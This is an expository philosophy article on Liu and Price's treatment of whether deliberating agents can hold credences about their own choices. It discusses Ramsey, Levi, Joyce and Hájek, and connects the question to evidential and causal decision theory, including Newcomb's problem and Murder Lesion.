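# Liu and Price on Ramsey, Joyce and whether deliberators can predict their own acts

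## Why would deciding what to do rule out predicting what you will do?

Decision theory studies how someone should choose when she is unsure what will result from her choices. Most versions use credences and utilities. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability, so someone with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow has credence 0.3 in no rain. A *utility* is a number that measures how much she values an outcome. To find an option's *expected utility*, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence that it will result, then adds up the products. The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. For example, a bet on a fair coin that gains her 10 units of utility on heads and loses her 4 on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so it is better than doing nothing, which has an expected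 utility of 0.

People have credences about coins, the weather and one another, but credences about their own choices are odder. Suppose a woman in a restaurant has to choose between red and white wine. The waiter has served her before and thinks it 70% likely that she will order red. She may have thought so too on the way to the restaurant. Can she still think so while she is deciding?

Hájek discusses nearly this example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), and his answer is yes. She is uncertain what she will order, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty, so he sees no reason why she should not put a number on it. Other philosophers find the number absurd. The pragmatist Isaac Levi gave their view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction" (DCOP). According to DCOP, while an agent is deciding whether to do something, she has, or at least should have, no credence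 that she will do it. A credence of that kind is called an *act credence*. Defenders of DCOP mean that there should be no number at all, rather than a low one or fifty-fifty.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of this dispute is about words. They start from Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who gave the first systematic account of credence in the 1920s. They find that DCOP holds in Ramsey's account for a specific reason, but that it takes very little to make it fail.

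DCOP covers only the diner's credences about the choice she is now making. The waiter can still have a credence about what she will order, and she can still predict her choices at other times. In a 1929 manuscript, *General Propositions and Causality*, Ramsey allowed that a person can treat her own future conduct as a question of fact ("Shall I be able to keep it up?"), but only by dissociating herself from her future self. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, gives an everyday example. He can say now that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, meaning that he does not expect a heat wave or an offer of a thousand marks to wear them. The remark is out of place once he has to decide whether to put them on.

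In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak claim, that a deliberating agent does not give any of her options a probability of exactly 0 or 1, from a strong claim, that she gives them no probability at all. DCOP is the strong claim, though Levi uses a version of the weak one to argue for it.

Philosophers are still working on the intuition behind this view. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a decision as giving you a view of your future, as a prediction does, but one based on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence about what is likely. In one of its cases, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will use it to make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You predict that you will go, but you have not decided to. Even if there are two ways to form a view of what you will do, it does not follow that nobody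 can hold both views at once. Ramsey's account of belief offers a more exact reason to think that nobody can.

### Ramsey's gambles

Ramsey wanted a logic of partial belief, so he needed a way to measure beliefs. He took the degree of a belief to be how far we are prepared to act on it, not the strength of the feeling that comes with it. The traditional test was to propose a bet and see what odds the person would take, which Ramsey thought "fundamentally sound". He wrote that in a sense we are betting all our lives, since whoever goes to the station is betting that a train will run.

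Liu and Price write G(p, α, β) for a gamble that gives the agent α if the proposition p is true and β if it is false. Provided that her preferences among such gambles satisfy certain conditions of coherence, there is a probability function P and a utility function U such that she ranks the gambles by

EU[G(p, α, β)] = P(p)U(α) + (1 − P(p))U(β).

In the model, an observer can work backward from an agent's choices to her credences. Suppose she is indifferent between a sure 7 units of utility and a gamble that yields 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Then 7 = P(rain) × 10, so her credence in rain is 0.7. In the model, having that credence is just being disposed to choose some gambles over others.

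Now try to measure an act credence in the same way. Let A be the coin bet from before, G(heads, 10, −4), and suppose she is deciding whether to accept it. To find her credence that she will, we have to offer her a second gamble, B = G(I accept A, γ, δ), which pays γ if she accepts A and δ if she refuses. The trouble is that she settles which of the two prizes B pays. If she takes B, she has simply added a fixed reward of γ to accepting A and a fixed reward of δ to refusing it. Liu and Price list the four things she can do. With A worth 3, and 0 for leaving everything as it was, here is what each comes to for two different versions of B:

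| What she does | Value to her | If γ = 2 and δ = 1 | If γ = 0 and δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts A, accepts B | γ + EU(A) | 5 | 3 |
| Refuses A, accepts B | δ | 1 | 6 |
| Accepts A, refuses B | EU(A) | 3 | 3 |
| Refuses A, refuses B | status quo | 0 | 0 |

With the first version, she accepts both gambles and has 5. With the second, she refuses A, accepts B and has 6. Her credence in heads affects these figures through the 3, but her supposed credence that she will accept A isn't used to calculate them.

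Including a person's credence that they will accept A does not help. If B worked like the gamble on rain, the second version would be worth (1 − r) × 6 to someone whose credence in accepting A was r, which is 0.6 if r = 0.9 and 5.4 if r = 0.1. But if offered this B, people with either credence would turn down A and collect the 6. Changing the prizes changes what they do, but both still make the same choice.

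Liu and Price compare the agent to someone facing a bank of switches, each of which she is free to turn on or off. Her settings reveal what she believes about the rest of the world. But adding a switch for a bet B on whether she accepts bet A only changes her reward for accepting or declining A. This difficulty disappears if B is about a different occasion. She can bet on whether she will accept A next week, or on whether she accepted it last year, if she has forgotten.

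Ramsey seems to have seen this point. He wrote that p is "something it is within our power to make true or false" when we ask what will happen if we do p. We need a degree of belief in the result *given* p, which we can have without any definite degree of belief in p. The diner may well want to know how likely a headache is if she drinks the red, but she can leave open how likely she is to drink it.

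As a result about Ramsey's model this seems to me beyond dispute.

How much the argument shows about people depends on what a credence is. If a credence is just a disposition to choose among gambles, then a deliberating agent has no credences about the acts she is deciding between. If it is instead a state of mind that gambles usually reveal, then the argument shows only that gambles don't reveal her credences about those acts.

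### Spohn, Levi and the trouble with bets

Spohn had given two arguments for the same conclusion, and the first does not involve bets. A decision maker needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like the result. She then picks the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may". Since probabilities for acts don't affect her choice, and nobody could infer them from her choices or preferences, Spohn thinks a model of her decisions should not contain them.

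Spohn himself points out that this gap must extend to other credences. Suppose the diner's credence in a headache is 0.5 given red and 0.1 given white. If her overall credence in a headache were 0.3, her credence in ordering red would have to be (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5. So while she deliberates she can have no overall credence in a headache either, or in anything else whose probability varies with what she orders.

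Rabinowicz asks why a deliberating agent should discard a credence about her own act if it does her no harm. If a diner had good evidence on the way to the restaurant that she would order red wine, opening the wine list does not refute it. Hájek adds that a credence that vanishes when deliberation starts and returns when it ends breaks the usual Bayesian rule that credences change only in response to evidence. Rabinowicz also thinks act credences can be useful in deliberation, because an option that looks unattractive and that the agent is very unlikely to take anyway deserves less of her time.

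Spohn's other argument is about betting rates. A person's betting rate is the highest price she would pay for a bet, divided by the stake, which is the amount the bet pays out if she wins. For a bet on rain, the rate stays the same as the stake grows, so someone who would pay up to 7 for a stake of 10 would pay up to 14 for a stake of 20. For a bet on her own act, the rate changes with the stake. Suppose white wine is worth 7 to the diner and red is worth 3. A bet on red will make red the better choice only if her net gain, the stake minus the price, is more than 4. Rabinowicz, reconstructing the argument, uses a stake of 15 at a price of 10. The gain is 5, so she buys the bet and orders red. With a stake of 6 at a price of 4, the ratio of price to stake is the same, but the gain is only 2, so she declines. The highest price she would pay for a bet on red is always the stake minus 4. Her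 "rate" is therefore about 0.73 for a stake of 15, a third for a stake of 6, and zero for a stake of 4, so it doesn't measure how confident she is of anything.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a bet on the option the diner prefers. The bet pays 10 if she orders white. Without it, white gives her 7 and red gives her 3. If she buys it for 9, white gives her 7 + 10 − 9 = 8 and red gives her 3 − 9 = −6. So she does best to buy the bet and order white, and this holds at any price below 10. Her betting rate on white is therefore 10/10 = 1. If her credence is her betting rate, she is certain that she will order white.

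Levi holds that an option is available to an agent only if she regards it as a serious possibility that she will take it, which is his version of the weak claim. A diner who prefers white wine, and so is certain she will order it, therefore has only one option. The same goes for every other decision, so only the best options are ever available and the rules of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi wants rules that sometimes exclude something an agent could do, so he denies that a deliberating agent has act credences at all. He thinks this also counts against some leading decision theories.

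Hájek objects to what Levi means by "available". Someone who is certain that she will order white can still order red. This objection is hard to answer unless one already shares Levi's notion of an option. She may also be certain that she will choose the better wine and still need a few minutes to work out which one that is.

Rabinowicz objects instead to Levi's use of the bet. He argues that Levi has shown that the diner would order white and buy the bet as a package, but it does not follow that she would buy the bet on its own. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be ready to change lanes and accelerate, but if he is unsure whether he will change lanes, he should not accelerate. Levi replies that his case leaves no room for such doubts, because the diner can choose the package itself. Rabinowicz largely concedes this. He grants that if all credences are betting rates, a deliberating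 agent has no act credences, but he thinks we should reject the assumption that all credences are betting rates.

A bet can interfere with the event it is about, and then the betting rate is a poor guide to the credence. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, because he does every night. But if he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he imagines he would be awake and panicking at 5 a.m. The bet would lower his confidence, but nobody would infer that he had no credence beforehand.

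That is enough to refute the claim that credences simply are betting rates. But the sleeper is less like the diner than Hájek suggests. Rabinowicz discusses bets that an agent forgets as soon as she makes them. A bet for a million wouldn't keep the sleeper awake if she had forgotten it, so with this idealization we could measure her credence. The idealization doesn't help with the diner, because she chooses her wine and her bet at the same moment and has no time to forget the bet.

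Rabinowicz does describe one betting arrangement that might measure the deliberator's credence in her own act. She commits to a stake and a price, and the other party then decides whether she buys or sells the bet. As long as she has no idea which it will be, the deal gives her no new reason to order either wine. Suppose her credence that she will order red is 0.7, the stake is 10 and the price is 6. She expects to gain 1 as buyer and lose 1 as seller, so she will refuse if she judges deals by their worst case. Both sides break even only at a price of 7, so the price she accepts would reveal her act credence. But she must know nothing about the other party's intentions, and must follow a cautious rule of choice that goes beyond Ramsey's model. Rabinowicz admits that such conditions are rare and does not recommend the method for actual use.

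Levi says he always meant his argument to be conditional on credences and betting rates coinciding, and he does not call act credences incoherent. On his view, an agent may have act credences that are unconnected to her bets, but they are then "a useless epiphenomenon" for the purposes of deliberation. By this stage the two sides agree that ordinary bets cannot measure act credences, but disagree about whether act credences are still worth having in the theory.

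### A phone that predicts its owner

Liu and Price agree with Rabinowicz at least that one can extend Ramsey's model to include act credences. Their own extension is deliberately trivial. They imagine that the agent has a digital assistant, Siri, which keeps a running estimate of how likely he is to do various things, based on his Facebook likes, dinner reservations and Amazon purchases. A hybrid model then uses the agent's own credences where he has them and Siri's where he does not. When he opens the wine list, Ramsey's model assigns no credence to "I will order red", but if Siri's estimate is 0.8, the hybrid model assigns it 0.8. DCOP therefore fails for the agent and Siri taken together, though it still holds for the agent alone.

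Liu and Price call the example trivial and draw a serious moral from it. DCOP is true or false of agents *as some model describes them*. Anyone who wants to defend it, or attack it, as a thesis about agents as such had better first say what an agent is. (James Joyce, who rejects DCOP, has a far more developed model with act credences in it.)

Siri's 0.8 is arguably no more the man's own credence than the waiter's 70% was the diner's. But the forecast need not come from a phone. Rabinowicz mentions the possibility of a mind with two modules, one that tracks what is likely and another that makes choices, with a barrier that keeps forecasts of the agent's present act from reaching the second. The forecast is then made within the agent's own mind, so it is much less clear that it belongs to somebody else.

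Liu and Price raise a further difficulty for defenders of DCOP in a footnote. Siri works from records of the man's past, which he can read as well as Siri can. Ramsey's model has no place for a credence about the man's current choice based on those records, but that does not explain why he could not form one.

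## Do Joyce and Levi really disagree?

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, rejects DCOP outright. He argues that an agent cannot reach a decision unless she has beliefs about what she will decide, so deliberation "mandates" prediction. Liu and Price think that he and Levi nevertheless agree on almost everything of substance, and that Joyce holds a version of DCOP under another name.

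Joyce's model separates a decision from the act it leads to. A diner might decide to order white wine, for example, and then lose her voice before she can order. If she regards the order as under her control, though, she is certain that she will order white if she decides to, and that she won't if she decides against it. Joyce calls this principle *Efficacy*. It makes her credence that she will order white equal to her credence that she will decide to. If she is 70% confident that she will decide on white and 30% confident of red, her credence that she will order white is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

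As she deliberates, her confidence that she will decide on white rises or falls with how good white looks compared with red. When she becomes certain of one decision, she has made it. Joyce's (2009) lecture slides, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, illustrate this with a rule from a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. At each step the agent multiplies her credence in an option by that option's expected utility, then divides by the average expected utility of all her options, weighted by her current credences. Suppose again that white is worth 7 to the diner and red 3, and that she starts at 0.5 for each. The weighted average is 5, so her credence in white becomes 0.5 × 7/5 = 0.7. The average is now 5.8, so her credence rises to 0.7 × 7/5.8, or about 0.84. After one more round it is 0.93, and it keeps climbing toward 1.

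The diner learns nothing new about her habits as her confidence grows. Joyce himself raises the objection that the agent seems to change her beliefs "on the basis of no evidence whatever", and he suspects that this is what really bothers people about act credences. He answers that beliefs about one's own decisions are *self-fulfilling*, meaning that under the right conditions, holding them makes them true. Suppose a nervous speaker knows that she will be calm if she believes she will be calm, and will panic if she believes she will panic. She will be right whichever she believes, so her evidence doesn't require her to hold either belief. The philosopher David Velleman, on whom Joyce draws, calls this "epistemic freedom". If the diner's beliefs about her decision work the same way, each increase in her confidence is itself evidence for that increase. Joyce admits that otherwise the process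 would be wishful thinking.

In a later paper Joyce drew a general principle from this, the *evidential autonomy thesis* (EAT). A deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not fit her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she already had about what she would do. Even if the diner ordered red on nine of her last ten visits, she can be certain that she will order white if she now decides on it. Like Ramsey, Joyce limits this freedom to the choice she is making now.

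### Intention or belief?

Ramsey would say that while the diner is choosing a wine, she has no belief that she will order white. She first forms an intention to order white, and because that intention is evidence about what she will do, she then comes to believe that she will order it. Joyce counts the intention itself as partly a belief and partly something like a desire, so for him the belief forms during the choice.

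Liu and Price think that "only a hair's breadth" separates Ramsey's account from Joyce's. Ramsey reserves the word "belief" for states that respond to evidence and ought to match the world. With an intention, the agent acts to make the world match it. To get from Ramsey to Joyce, we can either allow a special class of beliefs that need no prior evidence or stretch the word "evidence" so that these beliefs supply their own. On either account, the diner's record of ordering red does not settle the matter while she is choosing.

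Liu and Price interpret Levi in the same way. When he writes that a free agent cannot predict her act, he means that she cannot have a credence about it based on ordinary evidence. Joyce writes that she does predict it, but he means that she forms an intention, and Levi would hardly deny that she can do that.

Like Levi, who speaks of a "useless epiphenomenon", Joyce calls act credences "a kind of epiphenomena", by-products that explain nothing themselves but accompany things that do. In the diner example, her act credences do not affect the values 7 and 3. If she had started at 0.1 for white instead of 0.5, she would have needed six rounds rather than three to get past 0.9, but she would still have ended up with white. Joyce thinks it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A", and Levi's position is consistent with that.

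Some of the dispute remains after translation, though. Levi holds that DCOP is incompatible with *causal decision theory*, the rule of choosing the act that one expects to cause the best results. Joyce, one of the theory's main defenders, replies that nothing in it forces agents to predict their own acts. This disagreement is about the theory, not about how to use the word "belief". (Liu and Price quote Joyce as noting that his theory "requires deliberating agents to make predictions about their own actions", but in Joyce's abstract those words state Levi's charge, which Joyce goes on to reject.)

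Another difficulty is Joyce's claim, in his slides, that act probabilities during deliberation are "just predictions about future behavior". These predictions depend on the assumptions that the agent's current motives indicate the motives she will end up with, and that she is likely to act on those later motives. This looks like an inference from evidence about herself, of the kind the waiter might make if he could read her mind.

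Liu and Price give a partial answer in a footnote, where they distinguish a whole deliberation from the single steps within it. Between steps, even Ramsey could let the diner notice a half-formed intention and form a credence based on it. He would rule out such a credence only when she revises the intention. This distinction allows for Joyce's numbers, but it also means that an agent can have act credences at nearly every stage of a long deliberation, which most readers would take DCOP to deny.

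### Why ignore the evidence?

EAT itself still needs a defense, and self-fulfillment does not provide one. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one face and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed face up. But if we know before the toss that the coin favors tails, we would be foolish to ignore this. The evidence stops mattering only when the coin has landed. The diner's history with red likewise stops mattering once she has decided on white, but this is no more remarkable than it is with the coin. To be a distinctive claim about agents, EAT has to apply while she is still choosing.

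Self-fulfillment also leaves it unclear why a prediction can't be a reason to act. The diner might order red because she predicted that she would and she likes being right. As Liu and Price remark, this reason is rather self-satisfied, but that doesn't explain why it would be absurd. Perhaps such reasons are unstable. If the prediction helps to persuade her, she has a new reason to order red, and therefore new evidence about what she will do, so the prediction is out of date. Liu and Price think this answer is roughly right, but that it doesn't explain why the prediction couldn't be a reason to begin with.

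Liu and Price turn to Richard Moran, a philosopher who works on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory, but if they ask whether you believe it is raining now, you look out of the window. You answer a question about your mind by answering one about the weather. Philosophers call this feature of thought *transparency*. Moran explains it by distinguishing two ways of knowing your own attitudes. On the *theoretical* route, you collect evidence about yourself as you would about anyone else. On the *deliberative* route, you make up your mind and thereby learn what you think. He extends this to action. Someone who asks himself "What am I going to do now?" normally answers by working out what to do, and he knows what he will do because he has decided.

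If this is right, the diner cannot use a prediction as a reason because, while she deliberates, her knowledge of what she will order comes from her choice, and she needs her reasons before she chooses. (She could still order red to prove an earlier prediction right, but then her reason is that she made the prediction, not that she is likely to order red.) Liu and Price also conclude that Joyce's "need not" is too weak, because it suggests that she may still use the evidence. In their view, she leaves the theoretical route when she starts to deliberate, so she no longer has that option.

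That goes further than Moran's examples do. You normally find out whether you believe it is raining by looking out of the window. But you might also notice that you have picked up an umbrella, which is the kind of evidence about your belief that an onlooker would use. Moran allows that a person "may have a purely predictive basis for knowing what he will do", and only contrasts this with the normal case of free action.

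### Miss Marple in the garden

Liu and Price (2019) defend the stronger claim against Hájek in *Heart of DARCness*, which takes its title from his acronym for DCOP. Hájek objected, among other things, that the diner would lose and regain her credence without evidence. In between, she would have a *credal gap*, a proposition to which she assigns no credence.

Liu and Price answer that gaps like this are common. Until lunch, Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. A constable who reported that she is 75% confident would mislead his superior, but he has no better number to give. Her gap also extends to other propositions, as Hájek complains that the diner's would. If she thinks that a guilty butler is likely to strike again, she has no settled credence that he will do so either.

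Anyone who wants to describe real, slow thinkers may therefore have to accept some gaps. But Marple's gap is not much like the diner's. Marple is in suspense because she has new evidence, whereas the diner is only choosing a wine. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference, and they accept that Marple's gap would disappear if she could think instantly. They do not discuss a further difference, which is how the two gaps respond to a bet. If someone made Marple bet on the butler's guilt in the middle of the afternoon, she would accept some odds and refuse others, so by Ramsey's own test she would have a credence. A bet cannot fill the diner's gap, because it changes what the diner has reason to order.

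Liu and Price also imagine two machines that choose by chance. One tosses an internal coin and can work out, while the coin is in the air, that it has a 50% chance of moving left. The other has no coin, so it unplugs its processor and tosses that, and it can't work out anything until the processor is back in place. If choosing takes up all our attention, we may be like the second machine and unable to predict a choice while we make it. That would be an accident of how we are built, and a phone could make the prediction for us.

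It is also doubtful that either machine deliberates. *Heart of DARCness* treats them only as models of choice. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) discusses act credences for a physical learning machine, and says it is hard to count randomly chosen actions as under the machine's control. So the first machine's 50% is weak evidence that a deliberating agent can predict herself.

Hájek also thinks that DCOP wrongly puts the diner in a worse position than the waiter. It would be odd if he could have a credence about her order and she could not, since she has his evidence about her habits and more, such as a slight inclination toward red that only she can feel. Liu and Price reply that Marple also knows more than the constable, and that this is why her opinion is in suspense. They add that the diner can learn what she will order by deciding, which the waiter cannot do, but that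 while deciding she gives up his way of finding out.

This explains how someone could know more and still have no settled view, but not why the diner couldn't notice her inclination toward red and judge that she will probably order it. In Hájek's most persuasive case, someone takes a long time to choose between jobs at two universities. When one raises its offer by $10,000, she naturally thinks it more likely that she will go there, though she hasn't yet decided.

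Liu and Price can allow this, because they accept credences that come from earlier, tentative deliberation. They exclude a credence that rests on theoretical evidence about herself while she is deliberating. That is much narrower than claiming she has no act credences. It would also be hard for her to apply. If she is 60% confident that she will take the job, it would be hard to tell how much of that confidence comes from weighing the offers and how much from watching herself weigh them.

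### Impossible, irrational or idle?

In *Deliberation and prediction*, a commentary on Hájek, Vavova argues that Hájek overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis. On this version, an agent can predict her own conduct while she deliberates, but she is mistaken to view it purely as an onlooker would. Vavova takes her main example from Berislav Marušić. A woman considering a marathon has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Another woman always keeps hers, but has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. The first woman would still be wrong to treat her 30% like the chance of winning a lottery, because whether she keeps training is up to her.

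She shouldn't ignore the figure either. A longtime smoker who ignores how hard it is to quit may try to do so in a way that guarantees failure. So on Vavova's view the agent keeps her credences, and there may be no gap to explain. Vavova leaves open exactly what changes when the outcome is up to the agent. The runner's credence that she will give up might be lower than her record suggests, or she might be less sure that her record is a good guide.

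The marathon is an awkward test of DCOP, since most of the choices that could go wrong are months away, and Ramsey, Levi and Joyce all allow predictions about later choices. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, separates predictions about later choices from predictions about the choice you are making now. If you expect that you would say something cruel to your mother on the phone, that may be a good reason not to call her. But suppose you are wondering whether to get up, and you think you will probably stay in bed. If you treat this as a reason to get up, and it persuades you, you are no longer likely to stay in bed, so your reason is gone. White concludes that such a prediction has no bearing on the choice. White takes no side on the more controversial question of whether you can have the credence at all, but refers to Liu and Price's work among others.

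Liu and Price want to show more than irrelevance. They describe a guest at a bed and breakfast whose host asks whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. They grant that the second question might be pointless for an ordinary reason, such as his expectations changing too fast to report. But they think transparency gives a deeper reason, because once he has to decide, the second question just repeats the first.

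It probably would sound that way at breakfast. But the host could explain that she wants a forecast, and a guest who has dithered and then given in every morning that week could answer "probably" before he has made up his mind. Although that would be a poor answer to the first question, it seems neither impossible nor irrational as a forecast, provided he still goes on to decide.

The case for calling act credences idle is much stronger. Joyce, Levi, Spohn and White agree that being likely to do something is not in itself a reason to do it. But in his slides, Joyce describes choices in which what you are likely to do is evidence about what your acts would cause. In those cases, he thinks you should take that evidence into account before you act.

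## Do evidential and causal decision theory need probabilities for one's own acts?

Whether agents have credences about their own acts matters to evidential and causal decision theory, the two main theories of rational choice, because the theories use an agent's credences in different ways. Liu and Price draw few conclusions about how people should choose, and their paper does not argue for or against any decision theory, though Price has done so elsewhere.

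*Evidential decision theory* (EDT), which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), which Joyce defends, only an act's expected effects count. EDT ranks acts by V and CDT ranks them by U:

V(A) = Σ P(S|A)u(A, S)

U(A) = Σ P(K)u(A, K)

In the first formula, S ranges over the ways the world might be, u(A, S) is the utility of doing A if S is true, and P(S|A) is the agent's credence in S given that she does A. In the second, K ranges over *dependency hypotheses*, which are full statements of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. A very simple one might be "red wine would give me a headache and white would not".

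Neither formula contains P(A), the agent's credence that she will do A, but she may need P(A) to get the numbers that the formulas do contain. For EDT, this depends on what a conditional credence is. Textbooks usually define P(S|A) as P(S and A) divided by P(A), so an agent with no P(A) has no P(S|A) either. This definition also causes trouble for people who reject DCOP, because it leaves P(S|A) undefined when P(A) is zero, as Fusco (2023) points out in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. An agent who is certain that she won't do something therefore can't use EDT to work out how good it would be.

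The alternative is to treat conditional credences as basic, as Ramsey did. Liu and Price list several later philosophers who do the same, including Price and even Hájek, a critic of DCOP. If conditional credences are basic, an agent can follow EDT without act credences.

CDT is harder to separate from act credences, because U depends on the agent's overall credence in each K. If her credence in K would be different given different acts, she can't have an overall credence in K without act credences. The diner had no overall credence in a headache for the same reason.

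### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which EDT and CDT disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted she would take both. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, works through a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility, V for taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. V for taking both is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So EDT recommends taking one box.

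Under CDT, the agent instead calculates U using her overall credence that the million is in the box, because she can't change what is already there. If p is her credence that she will take one box, her overall credence that the million is there is 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p), or 0.01 + 0.98p.

| Credence that she will take one box | Credence that the million is there | U(one box) | U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
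| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

CDT compares only figures within a row. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in every row, so CDT recommends it whatever p is. EDT's two figures are in different rows. One box is worth $990,000 to someone certain that she will take one, and both boxes are worth $11,000 to someone certain that she will take both.

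Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, derives a general result of this kind for versions of CDT that use credences about what would happen if the agent acted. Given assumptions that classical causal decision theorists accept, those credences must equal EDT's conditional credences once we account for what the agent would believe on learning that she had done the act.

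Levi argues that the whole conflict depends on act credences. He describes the predictor's reliability as the probability that people take one box *given that the predictor predicted it*, and likewise for two. EDT needs the reverse, the probability of the prediction given the act, which also depends on how often the predictor makes each prediction. Suppose he predicts one-boxing for 100 people in every 10,000, and 99% of his predictions of each kind are right. Then 99 of those 100 take one box, but so do 99 of the other 9,900, so someone who takes one box has only an even chance of finding the million. EDT therefore needs overall probabilities for the predictions, and together with the predictor's reliability these imply probabilities for the acts. If DCOP is true, Levi concludes, Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem and doesn't set CDT against its rivals.

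Levi's argument depends on how he describes the predictor. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, discusses an earlier version of the argument and finds it more natural to specify how often the predictor is right about people who take one box and about people who take both. EDT can use those figures directly. Neal also notes that CDT doesn't need a credence about the prediction here, since taking both boxes is better whatever was predicted. So EDT and CDT can disagree about Newcomb's problem even for agents who have no credences about their own acts.

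Levi is right that the CDT formula needs a value for p. Without one, the agent knows that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, but not whether it is worth $11,000 or $991,000, so she couldn't use CDT to decide how much to pay to play.

He also claims that DCOP undermines Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey assigned probabilities to all propositions, including those about what the agent will do, so DCOP does rule out his system as he built it. But Levi accepts theories that use only the probabilities of consequences given acts, and he grants that these give acts the same expected utilities as Jeffrey's theory. DCOP therefore does not change which acts EDT recommends.

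### What an evidentialist can learn about herself

EDT doesn't need act credences, but its advice may change if an agent has them. Neal imagines that half of the people who face Newcomb's problem use a random method that gives them an 80% chance of taking one box, while the other half give themselves a 20% chance. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly and predicts whichever act is more likely, so he is right 80% of the time. But someone who knows she has chosen the 80% method can work out that the million is there whichever act the method produces, so EDT favors taking both boxes.

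The philosopher Ellery Eells thought that careful reflection would have a similar effect on any rational agent. Whatever lets the predictor foresee the agent's choice presumably affects that choice through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows those beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. Philosophers call this knowledge a *metatickle*, after the idea of a tickle that reveals what the predictor did. If Eells is right, EDT agrees with CDT in recommending that she take both boxes.

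With these payoffs, EDT favors one box only if the agent's credence that the million is there is more than 0.001 higher given that she takes one box than given that she takes both. The gap between these two credences starts at 0.98. Skyrms applied his model of rising and falling confidence to an evidentialist, assuming that the gap closes as she becomes certain of either act. In his model, her confidence can stop changing when she is nearly certain that she will take one box, because the gap has then shrunk to 0.001 and the two acts look equally good to her.

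Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, lets the gap keep closing even when the acts look equally good, arguing that the agent still has something to learn about herself. She may lean toward one box at first, but she always ends up taking both. Huttegger says this doesn't reconcile the two theories in every case, because they still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

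Huttegger's model tracks the agent's credence about her act throughout, but the advice changes because her probability of getting the million given one-boxing and her probability of getting it given two-boxing move closer together. Once they differ by less than 0.001, taking both boxes looks better to her whether she is 5% or 95% confident that she will. So the model supports Eells's claim that evidentialists should reflect on their beliefs and desires, but it is weaker evidence that they need credences about their acts.

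### Murder Lesion

The causal decision theorist can ignore her act credence in Newcomb's problem, because one option is better whatever was predicted, but not in Murder Lesion, which Andy Egan devised as a counterexample to CDT. In Joyce's version, you are aiming a gun at King Alfred. If you shoot and kill him, a golden age follows, worth 10. If you shoot and miss, he will have you tortured, worth −10. Refraining is worth 0. You may have a brain lesion that makes people's hands shake, so that they miss, but also tends to give them the nerve to shoot. Thirty percent of people have the lesion. Of these, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else.

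At first, your credence that you have the lesion is 0.3, and your credence that you will shoot is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. By CDT, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, which is better than refraining. But if you became certain that you would shoot, your credence in the lesion would rise to 0.75 and shooting would be worth −5. If you became certain that you would refrain, your credence in the lesion would fall to 0.125 and shooting would be worth 7.5. So becoming certain of either act would make CDT favor the other.

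EDT has no such difficulty. Given that you shoot, you probably have the lesion, so V for shooting is −5 and you should refrain. Egan also thinks you should refrain, and objects that CDT implies that you should shoot.

Joyce replies that CDT initially tells you only how to *evaluate* shooting. In his view, you shouldn't act on that evaluation until it includes all your evidence about what your acts would cause, which here includes evidence about what you are likely to do. You should also be able to believe that you will do what the evaluation favors. The initial evaluation fails this second condition because it favors shooting only while you think you probably won't shoot.

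So you keep deliberating. As you become more confident that you will shoot, you also become more confident that you have the lesion, and shooting looks worse. Deliberation settles when your credence in the lesion is 0.5, since shooting and refraining are then both worth 0. Your credence that you will shoot at that point depends on how you update your other beliefs:

- With *free updating*, you keep your credence in the lesion fixed at 0.75 given that you shoot and 0.125 given that you refrain. When you are 50% confident of shooting, shooting is still worth 1.25, so your confidence rises. At 70% it is worth −1.25, so your confidence falls. It settles at 0.6.
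- With *constrained updating*, you keep your credence that you will shoot fixed at 0.7 given that you have the lesion and 0.1 given that you don't. Being 50% confident of the lesion then makes you 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40% confident of shooting.

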